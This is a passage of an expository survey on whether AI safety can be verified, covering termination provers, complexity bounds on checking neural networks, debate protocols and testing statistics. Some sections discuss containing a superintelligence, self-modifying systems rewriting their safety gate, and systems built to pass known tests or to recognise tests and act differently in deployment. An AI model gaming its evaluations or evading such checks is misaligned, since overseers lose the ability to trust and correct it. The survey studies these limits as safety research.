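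Termination provers look for a quantity that falls on every pass through a loop and cannot fall forever. If a loop repeats while x is above zero and subtracts 1 from x each time, x is such a quantity. Other loops need more than one quantity. Suppose a loop repeats while the whole numbers x and y are both above zero, and each pass either lowers x and sets y to any whole number, or leaves x alone and lowers y. Neither number falls on every pass, but over any stretch of passes at least one of them has fallen, and neither can fall forever. The prover Terminator collects several quantities and checks that every possible stretch lowers at least one of them. When it finds a stretch that lowers none, it uses that stretch to look for another quantity, but it may never find enough of them to prove that the loop ends.

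Newer tools follow the same general plan. *AProVE (KoAT + LoAT)* (Lommen and Giesl) describes a prover that turns C code into rules about whole numbers. One component then searches for a proof that the program stops, and another for a proof that it doesn't. *ReFuncTion* (Moussaoui Remil and Urban, 2026) describes a tool with a weaker goal, which is to infer conditions under which a program is sure to stop.

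The termination category of SV-COMP (2026), a yearly contest between program verifiers, had 2,146 tasks. A verifier earns two points for correctly reporting that a program stops and one for correctly reporting that it can run forever. It earns nothing for answering "unknown", loses 16 points for a false alarm, and loses 32 for wrongly reporting that a program stops. The organisers weight the groups of tasks, so the total in the first column is not a count of programs.

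| Tool | Main termination category (maximum 3,734) | Linux device drivers (maximum 257) | Programs using the uthash library (maximum 64) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROTON | 3,368 | 37 | 54 |
| UAutomizer | 2,616 | 201 | 0 |
| AProVE | 2,077 | did not enter | did not enter |

UAutomizer must have been right about at least 159 of the 215 driver tasks, since only 42 of those tasks are worth two points. PROTON won the main category with 90% of the points but earned few on the drivers, while UAutomizer earned none on the uthash programs. These gaps come from the limits of each tool's method, not from undecidability, because another tool did well wherever one did badly.

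Progress from year to year is just as uneven. *termCOMP ’26* (Frohn, 2026) reports on the July 2026 contest for termination provers, which covers rewriting systems (sets of rules for replacing one expression with another) as well as ordinary programs. A tool called MnM found 131 new proofs in one category. In another, Golem settled 459 more problems than before, and T2, which came out of the Terminator project, won again. There was no progress in three categories. A year without progress in one category is weak evidence of a limit, since a single tool can add 131 proofs in another.

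The provers also make mistakes. Frohn lists a faulty termination proof by AProVE and a problem on which two tools gave conflicting answers that nobody could reconcile. Such errors are one reason the contest also uses separate programs to certify some of the proofs.

People can write problems that most provers fail to solve. *Semantic Path Orders are Generalized Weighted Path Orders* (2026) records that, in tests with a one-minute limit, AProVE proved 1,036 rewriting systems terminating and NaTT proved 888. The paper's first author had written a secret problem for the 2026 contest. AProVE failed on it, and only Mint, a tool from the author's own team, solved it. Turing's theorem guarantees that every sound prover, including Mint, fails on some problems, but it doesn't prevent another prover from solving them.

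### Containing a superintelligence

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply Turing's argument to a superintelligence, a hypothetical agent far more intelligent than any human. They imagine a function that decides, for any program and any input, whether running the program would harm people. Then they write a program that runs an arbitrary computation in isolation and, if the computation stops, carries out a harmful operation. Running this program would harm people exactly when the computation stops, so the function would solve the halting problem.

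Alfonseca and colleagues extend the result from arbitrary programs to a superintelligence by assuming that the machine can run any program and that its input, the state of the world, can contain any program. Checking even one fixed machine then involves infinitely many questions, one for each input, and no checker can answer them all. But the assumption concerns what the machine could run, and a person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program, as Turing observed in a remark they quote. The theorem therefore applies equally to a person with unlimited paper and instructions.

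The form of containment they rule out is also demanding, because the controller must block every harmful run and allow every harmless one. The theorem does not apply to a controller that blocks every run it cannot show to be harmless, though such a controller will also block some harmless runs. In the proof, harm is an explicit operation, which a guard could refuse to carry out without predicting whether the computation before it will halt. Real harm is not marked in this way and may be very hard to recognise, but for reasons that have little to do with halting.

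Alfonseca and colleagues consider restricting the programs, but argue that a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change must use a general-purpose language and take in the state of the world, which they say existing verification methods cannot handle. This engineering judgement may be right, but the theorem doesn't support it. Programmers write device drivers in C, also a general-purpose language, and termination provers can determine whether many of those drivers terminate.

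Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the practical difficulty with the busy beaver, a small Turing machine that writes as many symbols as possible for its size before stopping. In 2021 the best known machine with five states ran for 47,176,870 steps, and no one had managed to prove that about 40 others never stop. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, determined which five-state machines stop, using a computer-checked proof, and confirmed the record. Alfonseca and colleagues explain that undecidability means the methods must keep growing more complex as the number of states rises, though it doesn't prevent an answer for a given number.

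### Machines built to halt

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that nobody can check an arbitrary AI system and propose building one that needs no such check. They start from a finite set of components and operations with proven properties and combine them only in ways that preserve those properties. This produces infinitely many systems, all proven to have those properties. One property they want is that the system always stops, which an ordinary neural network already does because each layer takes a fixed amount of computation.

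A network of this kind with an input of L bits has only 2ᴸ possible inputs, so a checker could in principle try them all. Since that takes too long, Melo and colleagues suggest a filter. A "judge" program examines each output, and if it rejects one, the system returns a harmless default answer that the judge is known to accept. Every output the system returns therefore satisfies the judge. The method doesn't require anyone to predict what the network will do, but someone has to write a judge that captures what people want, which Melo and colleagues call the main difficulty in practice.

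An AI agent calls a language model in a loop, so the agent may never stop even if every call is guaranteed to finish. Melo and colleagues propose a step counter that forces the agent into a final state. The judge would also have to assess whole sequences of actions, because a harmful plan can consist of steps that each look harmless.

They also claim that once a system is sure to halt, its other properties become decidable. That holds only when the number of possible inputs is finite. If inputs can be of unlimited length, no checker can tell, for every program that always halts, whether some input makes it give a forbidden answer. The claim is correct for a machine with a fixed input size and step limit, where the remaining barrier is computing time.

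### Gumbau Mezquita's reply

Gumbau Mezquita argues that considering only finite, halting machines just moves the difficulty elsewhere. The argument rests on a 1950 theorem by Boris Trakhtenbrot about finite structures, which are finite collections of things with relations between them, such as ten computers and a list of which are connected. Trakhtenbrot proved that no program can tell, for every sentence of first-order logic, whether it is true in all finite structures. The proof again relies on the halting problem. A sentence can describe a complete run of a Turing machine as a grid, with one row for each moment, and a finite grid can fit that description only if the machine stops.

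A safety guarantee for one machine doesn't need a general checker. The machine has limited memory, so the guarantee must cover only the finitely many configurations that fit in it. Gumbau Mezquita accepts in Corollary 2 that exhaustive search can check a single fixed structure. The undecidable case comes from considering "all configurations up to size n, for all n", where "for all n" removes the limit on size. Even without that limit, the theorem rules out only a method that works for every sentence. People can still prove particular sentences, as Lipton and Snyder did for take-grant systems of any size.

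Gumbau Mezquita wants the broader guarantee because a system that rewrites itself may turn into a configuration that nobody checked. The paper describes self-modification as a rule that takes the text of one program and produces the text of the next. If the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one and meets some technical conditions, then by Rice's theorem no checker can tell, for every program, whether an update leaves its safety status unchanged.

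The paper concludes that no checker can predict the effect of an update even on programs already known to be safe. That doesn't follow, and the paper's own example contradicts it. In the example, a program is safe if it gives an answer for every input, and the updated program answers only the input 0. The update therefore makes every safe program unsafe, so a checker can always predict its effect on those programs.

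The claim holds with a different example. In this one, a program is safe if it answers 0 to the input 0, and the updated program first runs the old version on the input 1 and then answers 0. The new version is safe exactly when the old one stops on the input 1, and knowing that the old one was safe doesn't help determine whether it stops. So for some update rules, there is a structural limit on predicting whether safety will last.

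A designer may not need the prediction. The new version exists as text before anyone runs it, so a fixed gate can block it until the gate has checked a proof that it is safe. If the first version is safe and the gate admits only proven successors, then by induction every later version is safe too. Gumbau Mezquita discusses this approach, known as proof-carrying code, but maintains that a chain of certificates never adds up to a certificate of lasting safety. The induction shows that it does when the gate refuses unproven versions.

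The paper identifies the gate's main drawbacks. The system must wait for each check, and it loses safe improvements whose proofs are too long or can't be found. The system must also be unable to rewrite the gate. If it could propose a replacement, the old gate would need a proof that the new gate's proofs are trustworthy. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent proof system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove even its own consistency, so a gate could not fully establish the trustworthiness of a successor that uses the same proof system. An alternative is to limit the system to a small set of permitted changes, and Gumbau Mezquita concedes that the theorem may then not apply.

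### Supervisors and finite tests

Gumbau Mezquita argues that replacing a fixed checker with another AI system leads to an infinite regress, because an adequate supervisor must be as expressive as the system it supervises and so needs a supervisor of its own. This proof assumes that every supervisor also rewrites itself, with an update rule that can make it unsafe, so it doesn't apply to a supervisor that doesn't change. A supervisor also doesn't have to work out the other system's behaviour unaided. If the supervised system must supply a proof, the regress can end at a small fixed program that checks the proof line by line, and people can examine that program once.

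Theorem 9 is the paper's broadest claim about practical checking. It covers verifiers that observe a system's behaviour on a finite set of inputs at each stage of its development and approve the system if all the observed behaviour is correct. For any such verifier, some system passes at every stage even though it violates the property being checked at every stage. The proof constructs a system that behaves correctly on exactly the inputs the verifier will observe and incorrectly on all others.

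This works because the system's builder already knows which inputs the verifier will use. If the verifier draws its test inputs at random after the system is fixed, the builder cannot prepare for them, just as the supplier in Freivalds' check cannot prepare for an unknown vector. A system that fails on one input in a thousand has about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 independent random tests. The tests can still miss rarer failures, and they give evidence only about inputs like those drawn.

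The theorem also covers only verifiers with black-box access. Anyone who read the code of the system in the proof would find the instruction to behave well on the listed inputs and badly elsewhere. Gumbau Mezquita argues that any verifier that finishes can examine only a limited part of a system's behaviour, but a proof about code can cover infinitely many inputs at once. For example, if a program doubles any whole number it receives, one line of algebra shows that every answer is even.

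The paper's conclusion that verifiably safe artificial general intelligence (AGI) is not an engineering target therefore depends heavily on its definition of "general". Under this definition, a system is general only while it keeps changing what it computes through unrestricted self-modification. A system whose program never changes is narrow, however capable it is. For systems that are free to rewrite themselves in any way, the theorems do rule out a checker that is always right about the next version. A developer who gives up that freedom, by accepting a gate or a restricted set of updates, can still aim for a guarantee. Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that the theorems cannot settle whether a particular deployed system will ever fail in the way they describe.

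### Complexity and trust

Two further results depend even more on their definitions. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) considers records of single interactions, each containing an input, an output and a policy. The Kolmogorov complexity of a record is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Hasan proves that, for any fixed sound proof system and any large enough n, no proof in that system establishes that a record both complies with its policy and has complexity above n.

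Suppose such proofs existed for n = 1,000,000. A short program could search through all proofs until it found one and then print the record. The program needs only a fixed amount of code plus about 20 bits to specify n, so the record's complexity would be far below a million after all.

The argument depends only on the difficulty of proving a record's complexity, and would work just as well without the policy. It therefore doesn't support Hasan's conclusion that, assuming compliant records are plentiful, no verifier can certify all of those above a given complexity. For example, if the policy requires the car's recorded speed to be below 50, a verifier can certify every compliant record by reading the speed, however complex the rest of the record is. Hasan recommends attaching a proof to each decision, which the theorem doesn't rule out.

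Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, prove that no AI system can have all three qualities in the title. A system is accurate if it is never wrong, though it may answer "don't know". It is trusted if people assume it is accurate. It reasons at human level if it can solve every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

For any accurate system A, one can construct a program D that takes the text of a program p and a supposed record of a run of A. If the record is genuine and shows A concluding that p always stops, D runs p on these same two inputs and returns a different answer from p's. Otherwise D stops at once. Because A is accurate, D only runs programs that stop, so D always stops too. But A can never conclude this. If it did, someone could give D its own text and the record of that run, and D would have to return an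 answer different from its own. So A must answer "don't know" about D, while anyone who trusts A to be accurate can prove in a few lines that D always stops.

The result depends on treating trust as a premise. The human's proof assumes that A is accurate. A cannot use that assumption, and without it the human's proof fails too. Engineers could add the premise to A, but another program would then cause the same problem for the enlarged system. Panigrahy and Sharan describe their result as worst-case and note that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

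## Proofs that checking takes too long in the worst case

When an AI system and its inputs have a fixed size, the barrier to checking it is computing time, not undecidability. Complexity theory studies how the time or memory needed to solve a problem grows with the size of its input. Several papers use theorems from this field to argue that AI systems cannot be verified.

### P, NP and satisfiability

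The standard example is Boolean satisfiability, or SAT. A formula combines variables that are each true or false, as in "(a or b) and (not a or c) and (not b or not c)". The problem is to decide whether some choice of values makes the whole formula true. In this example, setting a and c to true and b to false works. Three variables allow only eight choices, but 100 variables allow about 10³⁰, and a computer that tested a billion a second would need 40 trillion years to test them all.

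P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some program solves in polynomial time. NP is the class in which every "yes" has a short certificate that a program can check in polynomial time. For SAT, the certificate is a choice of values that makes the formula true. coNP is the class in which every "no" has such a certificate. Whether a formula is true under every choice of values is a coNP question, because a choice that makes it false is a certificate for "no". Safety questions often have this form. One bad input proves a system unsafe, but nobody knows of an equally short way to prove, in every case, that no bad input exists.

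A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and a program can translate every other NP problem into it in polynomial time. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that SAT is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time method for SAT would give one for every problem in NP, and P would equal NP. Most researchers believe that the two classes differ, but the question was still open in December 2026. An NP-completeness proof is therefore strong evidence, but not proof, that a problem is hard in the worst case.

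### Million-variable formulas and 420-variable formulas

In the early 1990s, a few hundred variables were about the limit for SAT solvers. In 2014 Moshe Vardi wrote that solvers used in industry routinely handled more than a million. In 2020 Johannes Fichte, Markus Hecher and Stefan Szeider ran 20-year-old solvers on new machines and new solvers on 20-year-old machines, and found that better algorithms had contributed at least as much to the improvement as better hardware.

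The main advance was learning from contradictions. A solver guesses a value for one variable, follows the consequences, and repeats this until it reaches a contradiction. It then identifies which guesses caused the contradiction and adds a clause that forbids that combination. One such clause can eliminate an enormous number of choices.

In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a solver to study ways to colour the whole numbers with two colours so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. Such a colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825. Ruling out all 2⁷⁸²⁵ colourings took about two days on 800 processor cores, and the proof filled about 200 terabytes.

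Yet the same kind of solver can fail on much smaller formulas. The claim that 21 pigeons fit into 20 holes with no two sharing a hole can be written as a formula with only 420 variables. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution, the rule of reasoning behind these solvers, needs exponentially long proofs to refute such formulas as the number of pigeons grows. A person or a solver that can count refutes them at once. The number of variables is therefore a poor guide to how long solving takes, and some of the barriers apply only to one method of solving.

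### From formulas to neural networks

The main step in Katz and colleagues' 2017 proof that checking ReLU networks is NP-complete, on which Agarwal also relies, turns any formula into a network:

1. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1.
2. Each clause becomes a unit. For "a or b or c", the unit computes ReLU(1 − a − b − c), which is 1 if all three are false and 0 if at least one is true. "Not a" enters as 1 − a.
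3. Further units compute a number for each variable that is zero if the input is exactly 0 or 1 and positive in between.
4. The property to check is that no input makes all these numbers zero at once. It fails exactly when the formula has a choice of values that works.

A checker that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every formula. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of test networks built this way from 100 random formulas with up to 100 variables. Four of the competing tools solved all 100, so networks made from an NP-complete problem are not always hard to check.

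For any fixed pattern of units being on or off, the network reduces to a linear formula, and standard methods quickly find any bad input that fits the pattern. The difficulty is the number of patterns, which grows only with the units that could be either on or off. Katz and colleagues worked on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 units, which allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns. But if a verifier can show that 280 of the units each stay on or stay off for all the inputs in question, only about a million patterns remain.

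### Bounds and branches

A network with three units can show how verifiers determine the sign of the value entering each ReLU. Its inputs x and y each lie between −1 and 1. The units are A = ReLU(x + y + 3), B = ReLU(x − y − 3) and C = ReLU(x − y), and the output is A + B − C. The verifier must prove that the output is always above 0.5.

The simplest method tracks the range of each quantity. The sum inside A lies between 1 and 5, so A is always on. The sum inside B lies between −5 and −1, so B is always off. Only C could be either on or off, which leaves two of the eight on/off patterns. Combining the ranges puts the output between −1 and 5, which isn't enough to prove the property.

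That range is too wide because the method ignores that A and C depend on the same x and y. Linear bound propagation keeps track of this by replacing C with a straight line that is never below it, (x − y)/2 + 1. The output is then at least x/2 + 3y/2 + 2, which is never below 0, but this tighter bound is still not enough.

The verifier now branches on C. If C is off, the output is x + y + 3. If C is on, it is 2y + 3. Both are at least 1, so the property holds. Branch-and-bound repeats these steps on large networks. It computes bounds, discards the branches proved safe, and splits those still unsettled.

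The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) reports that methods based on bounds work well in practice, although they sometimes fail because the bounds are too loose. The competition results give a rough idea of how much branching helps. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that uses bounds without branching, proved 544 properties. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines bounds with branching, proved 1,982, though it also benefited from a graphics processor.

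### What the 2026 competition solved

The main track of the 2026 competition had 3,373 tasks, each with a time limit. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN solved 3,164, or 94%, either by proving the property or by finding an input that breaks it. They counted one of its answers as incorrect. Vibecheck came second, solving 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, so the labour needed to build a verifier may be falling.

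| Networks | Parameters in each | Tasks solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |

When researchers first checked the ACAS Xu properties, some checks took days and others never finished. Three tools now solve all of them within a limit of 116 seconds per property. Size alone doesn't explain which networks are hard to verify, since the largest network in the table was easy and the small transformers were the hardest. The VGG-16 tasks range from changing one pixel to changing all of them, and a small enough change probably leaves most units fixed as either active or inactive.

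Another tool, ACT, approved all 200 transformer tasks, but this is weak evidence that it is better. The task designers had removed most images for which an attack could find a counterexample, so a tool that wrongly approved everything would also have scored well.

More computing time doesn't reliably resolve the remaining cases. Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 properties of six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per property, and 5% remained undecided. For one pair of networks, widening the layers raised the undecided share from 6.6% to 14.3%. For a similar pair tested with larger changes to the image, widening made no difference.

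These networks are much smaller than current language models. Kimi K2, an open-weight language model released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG-16 and 13 million times as many as the larger of the two transformers. The properties checked are also much narrower than anything people want from a chatbot. For the transformers, the property is that a classifier gives the same answer when every pixel value changes by at most 1/255.

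One set of tasks concerns language, including whether a system recognises when users ask if they are talking to a machine. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the tools check only a small classifier that takes those numbers as input. The tools found counterexamples in 662 of the 1,080 tasks, which means they completed those checks and the classifier failed them. However, each counterexample is a set of numbers that may not correspond to any real sentence.

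### Yao's Alignment Trap

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) argues that verifying the safety of highly capable AI is computationally intractable. Given any Boolean formula with m variables, Yao builds a policy that receives m bits as the variables' values and acts safely if they make the formula true and unsafely otherwise. Checking that the policy is safe on every input therefore means checking that the formula is true for every choice of values, which is coNP-complete.

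The proof covers only error tolerances below 1/2ᵐ, and a single bad input out of the 2ᵐ exceeds that. So although the abstract describes the result as holding "even for non-zero error tolerances", the theorem in effect still requires a policy with no bad inputs.

Yao also claims that a tolerance of one in a billion, typical of aviation, falls in the intractable region for any sufficiently complex system, but the theorem covers that tolerance only for short inputs. One in a billion is below 1/2ᵐ only when m is at most 29, and a policy with 29-bit inputs has only about 537 million possible inputs, so a computer can usually try them all. For longer inputs, random testing becomes an option, though it would take about three billion tests without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a policy meets the tolerance.

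Yao replies to such objections that a capable AI system will seek out edge cases, or behave well in tests and badly afterwards, so good average behaviour offers little reassurance. That is a sound reason to want safety on every input. However, the "worst case" in this reply is the worst input to a given system, while the worst case in the theorem is the hardest system to check. The three-unit network stays above 0.5 even on its worst input, and the proof needed only two cases.

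The hardest system to check matters if an opponent supplies it. Yao describes a policy whose dangerous behaviour depends on a secret cryptographic key, so finding that behaviour is as hard as breaking the encryption.

### Transformers that count

*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) contains the EXPSPACE result for transformers. The result applies to unique-hard-attention transformers, in which each position takes information from exactly one other position, whereas language models blend information from many. Such a transformer reads a string of symbols and accepts or rejects it. The result concerns the problems of deciding whether a transformer accepts any string at all and whether two transformers accept exactly the same strings.

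The proof relies on counting. A small transformer can check that a string lists the numbers 0000, 0001, 0010 and so on up to 1111, because it only has to compare each number with the previous one. If rows of such numbers form a grid, the transformer can also compare each cell with the cell above it. This lets a transformer whose size grows only polynomially with n check every step of a counter with 2ⁿ binary digits. A checker has to determine whether the transformer accepts any string, and the shortest string it accepts has at least 2^(2ⁿ) symbols, which is more than 10³⁰⁸ for n = 10.

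This result holds whether or not P equals NP, because EXPSPACE-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time solution. But it requires strings of unlimited length, and deployed language models read only a limited number of symbols at a time. If that limit is at most polynomial in the size of the transformer, the first question is in NP, because an accepted string is a certificate that anyone can check by running the transformer.

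Bergsträßer and colleagues also show that certain restrictions on how a transformer attends to earlier tokens make the first question somewhat easier, though their best method still takes exponential time. They think today's verifiers largely cannot handle transformers, and they suggest looking for kinds of transformer that cannot hold large counters.

### Questioning a stronger prover

All these results assume that the verifier works alone. The time needed to check a claim can change if the verifier can question someone with more computing power, even someone it doesn't trust. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and it includes NP and coNP. In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, proved that a polynomial-time verifier with access to random numbers can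 check any PSPACE claim by questioning a prover with unlimited computing power, in an exchange called an interactive proof.

Suppose the prover claims that "x or y" is true for three of the four choices of values for x and y. The expression x + y − xy is 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false, so the prover is claiming that the expression's four values add up to 3.

1. The prover adds up the cases y = 0 and y = 1 and sends the result, x + 1. The verifier puts in x = 0 and x = 1 and gets 1 + 2 = 3, as claimed.
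2. The verifier picks a random number for x, say 5, where x + 1 is 6. The prover must now justify the 6 and sends the original expression with x = 5, which is 5 − 4y. Its values at y = 0 and y = 1 are 5 and 1, which add up to 6.
3. The verifier picks a random number for y, say 7, where 5 − 4y is −23. It then works out x + y − xy at x = 5 and y = 7, also gets −23, and accepts.

A prover who claimed four choices would have to send a false expression in step 1. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so a random x almost always leaves the prover with another false number to justify. The verifier catches the last false number in step 3 by doing the calculation itself. As in Freivalds' check, the prover must commit to each answer before learning the next random number.

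With 100 variables, the exchange takes 100 rounds. If the formula has 400 clauses and both sides calculate modulo a prime above 2¹⁰⁰, the verifier accepts a false claim less than once in 10²⁵ attempts. The same method can show that no choice of values makes a formula true, although no known type of certificate is short for every such formula. But the prover may still have to go through all 2¹⁰⁰ cases, so the protocol shifts the work to the prover without removing it.

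The extra work of proving a computation can be modest if the prover has to do the computation anyway. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes zkGPT, a system descended from these protocols. zkGPT takes under 25 seconds to prove that a supplier correctly ran GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and the proof is about 101 kilobytes long. Such a proof doesn't show that the model's output is true or harmless.

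### Debate and hidden flaws

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei adapted the idea to AI training. In their proposal, called debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. Suppose they disagree about the total of a ledger with a million entries. The dishonest debater must give a subtotal for each half, and at least one subtotal is wrong. The honest debater picks a wrong subtotal, and they split that half again. After 20 rounds, one entry is left, and the judge can look it up. Irving, Christiano and Amodei showed that a polynomial-time judge can settle any PSPACE question if both debaters play perfectly.

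The honest debater in this example knows which half is wrong, but in 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described debates in which neither side knows where the flaw is. A dishonest debater presents an argument with, say, a thousand plausible steps for a false conclusion. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false without knowing which step is wrong. If only one step is wrong, challenging a step at random finds it one time in a thousand. The judge cannot reject every long argument in which nobody finds a flaw, since that would also rule out the correct ones. Debaters with unlimited computing power would find the flaw, but real debaters may not.

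In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a remedy called prover-estimator debate. One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives a probability for each. To win, the prover must show that a particular estimate is too high or too low. The estimator doesn't have to find the flaw. If it gives each of the thousand steps a probability of 99.9% and treats them as independent, the probability for the whole argument is about 37%. A prover who doesn't know where the flaw is cannot tell which estimate to challenge.

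"Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate" proves that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as the opponent needs, but only if the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities barely affect the conclusion. A correct argument with a thousand indispensable steps isn't stable, because if each step is given an independent 99.9% chance of being right, the conclusion's probability falls to about 37%. An honest debater therefore needs an argument that survives slight doubts about every step, and it isn't clear how many true claims have one.

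### Networks built for checking

Even without a prover, a developer can influence how long checking takes, because networks that compute the same function can differ greatly in how hard they are to check. Ladner and colleagues describe ReluSplitter, a tool that rewrites a network to have more unsettled units without changing its outputs. In the three-unit example, A is always on and equals x + y + 3. Replacing it with 3 + ReLU(x + y) − ReLU(−x − y) gives the same value but adds two unsettled units.

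Developers can also make checking easier. Two-level lattice networks have a structure that allows fast checking algorithms, and even the general-purpose α,β-CROWN solved all 32 competition tasks on them. Other developers train ordinary networks in ways that keep the bounds tight. Kaulen's six classifiers were trained this way, which helps explain why only 5% of their properties remained undecided.

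This training usually lowers accuracy. In the easier of two tests on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, Kaulen's narrower network classified 84% of the images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved that 66% were both correct and stable under small changes. In the harder test, the figures were 57% and 35%. Ordinary training can exceed 95% accuracy, but without this guarantee. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* describes theorems showing that networks simple enough for range-tracking can in principle approximate any continuous function, but constructing one probably takes exponential time.

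A complexity bound is good evidence that no checker is fast on every network of a given kind, though for NP-complete problems this assumes that P and NP differ. The bound doesn't imply a minimum failure rate for a network designed to be checked. It is an open question how much accuracy such a network loses, and how much longer it takes to train, in exchange for the guarantee.

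## Proofs that the evidence cannot settle the question

A verifier with unlimited computing time can still fail if its evidence fits more than one answer. One can prove this by finding two systems that produce the same evidence, only one of which has the property being verified. The verifier must return the same verdict on both, so it is wrong about one of them. The consensus proofs use the same argument, with a computer in the verifier's place.

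### The distance between two bodies of evidence

The argument still holds, in a weaker form, when the evidence from two systems differs slightly. Total variation distance (TV) measures this difference as the largest gap between the probabilities that the two systems give to the same set of results. It is 0 if each result has the same probability under both systems, and 1 if a verifier can always tell them apart. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, shows that if a coin toss decides which system a verifier receives, the lowest possible chance of a wrong verdict is (1 − TV)/2.

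For example, one system never fails and another fails at random on one prompt in a thousand. The faulty system has a 9.5% chance of failing at least once in 100 prompts, so the distance is 0.095 and the best verifier is wrong 45% of the time. After 3,000 prompts, it is wrong 2.5% of the time. The verifier's error is a tunable parameter here because each additional prompt increases the distance. It would be a structural limit if the distance were zero and stayed there with more evidence of the same kind.

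Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, applies the zero-distance case to tests of whether an AI system is aligned. A test can reach only a finite set of conversations. Suppose two systems give the same replies with the same probabilities in all of those conversations but respond differently elsewhere. If the tester follows the same procedure with both, every test record is equally likely under either system, so repeating the test cannot help distinguish them.

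Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with agents that must cross a grid containing lava. In all 1,000 test layouts, blue guardrails surround the bridge. One agent always avoids the lava. Another takes the safe path when it sees plenty of guardrails and otherwise takes a risky shortcut. Both pass every test, but half the layouts in deployment have no guardrails, and there the second agent takes the shortcut. Testing a few layouts without guardrails would probably distinguish the agents, but testing a million more with guardrails would not.

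The theorem assumes that such a pair of systems exists, so the proof adds little to the assumption. Santos-Grueiro presents the result as conditional, not universal. The theorem also allows systems to react to signs of testing, but the proof doesn't need this because the two systems only have to differ on something the tester never tries.

Such signs matter more when a tester imitates real use. Santos-Grueiro shows that if a system's observations carry I nats of information about whether it is in a test, the distance between its behaviour in tests and in deployment is at most √(2I). Telling two equally likely situations apart with certainty takes 0.69 nats. If the observations carry only 0.005 nats, the distance is at most 0.1. Developers can reduce this information by making tests more realistic, but experiments are needed to measure how well current models recognise tests.

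### What a clean test record shows

Suppose a tester draws n inputs independently from the same source as real use, and the system handles all of them correctly. If the system fails on a share p of inputs, its chance of passing every test is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. After 300 clean tests, this bound is 1%. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

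More tests can keep lowering this upper bound, but only in proportion to their number. Engineers who needed extremely reliable software worked out the consequences more than 30 years ago.

### One failure in a billion hours

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a requirement that civil airliners have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour of operation. They thought it unreasonable that the rule exempted software faults. They point out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

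By the 3/n rule, showing a failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) made a similar calculation at NASA of the expected time to the first failure, using a stricter requirement, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission.

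| Copies on test | Years without failure to show 10⁻⁹ per hour with 95% confidence | Expected years to the first failure at 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour mission |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 342,000 | 1,141,550 |
| 10 | 34,200 | 114,155 |
| 100 | 3,420 | 11,415 |
| 10,000 | 34 | 114 |

Testing more copies at once shortens the wait, but the total hours of testing stay the same. Butler and Finelli thought that the cost of fault-tolerant computers would rarely allow more than ten copies. With a million copies, three billion hours of testing would take about four months. Butler and Finelli's result also depends on how often the system receives an input. A flight control computer handles ten or more inputs a second. If a system receives only one a month, and a tester can check each input in a tenth of a second, the expected testing time is 16 days.

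A short test without failures can't show that a system is highly reliable. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that someone who has watched a system run for t hours without failure, and has no other information, should give it an even chance of running another t hours without failure. To give a system an even chance of running a million hours after testing it for only a thousand, a tester must have been nearly that confident before the test began.

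Other evidence could supply that belief, but it also has limits. A company's record with similar products helps only a little. Under Littlewood and Strigini's assumptions, eight successes out of eight give a 90% chance that the next product will also meet its target. A proof can cover every input, but it applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings. That description may not match reality, and the proof may contain mistakes.

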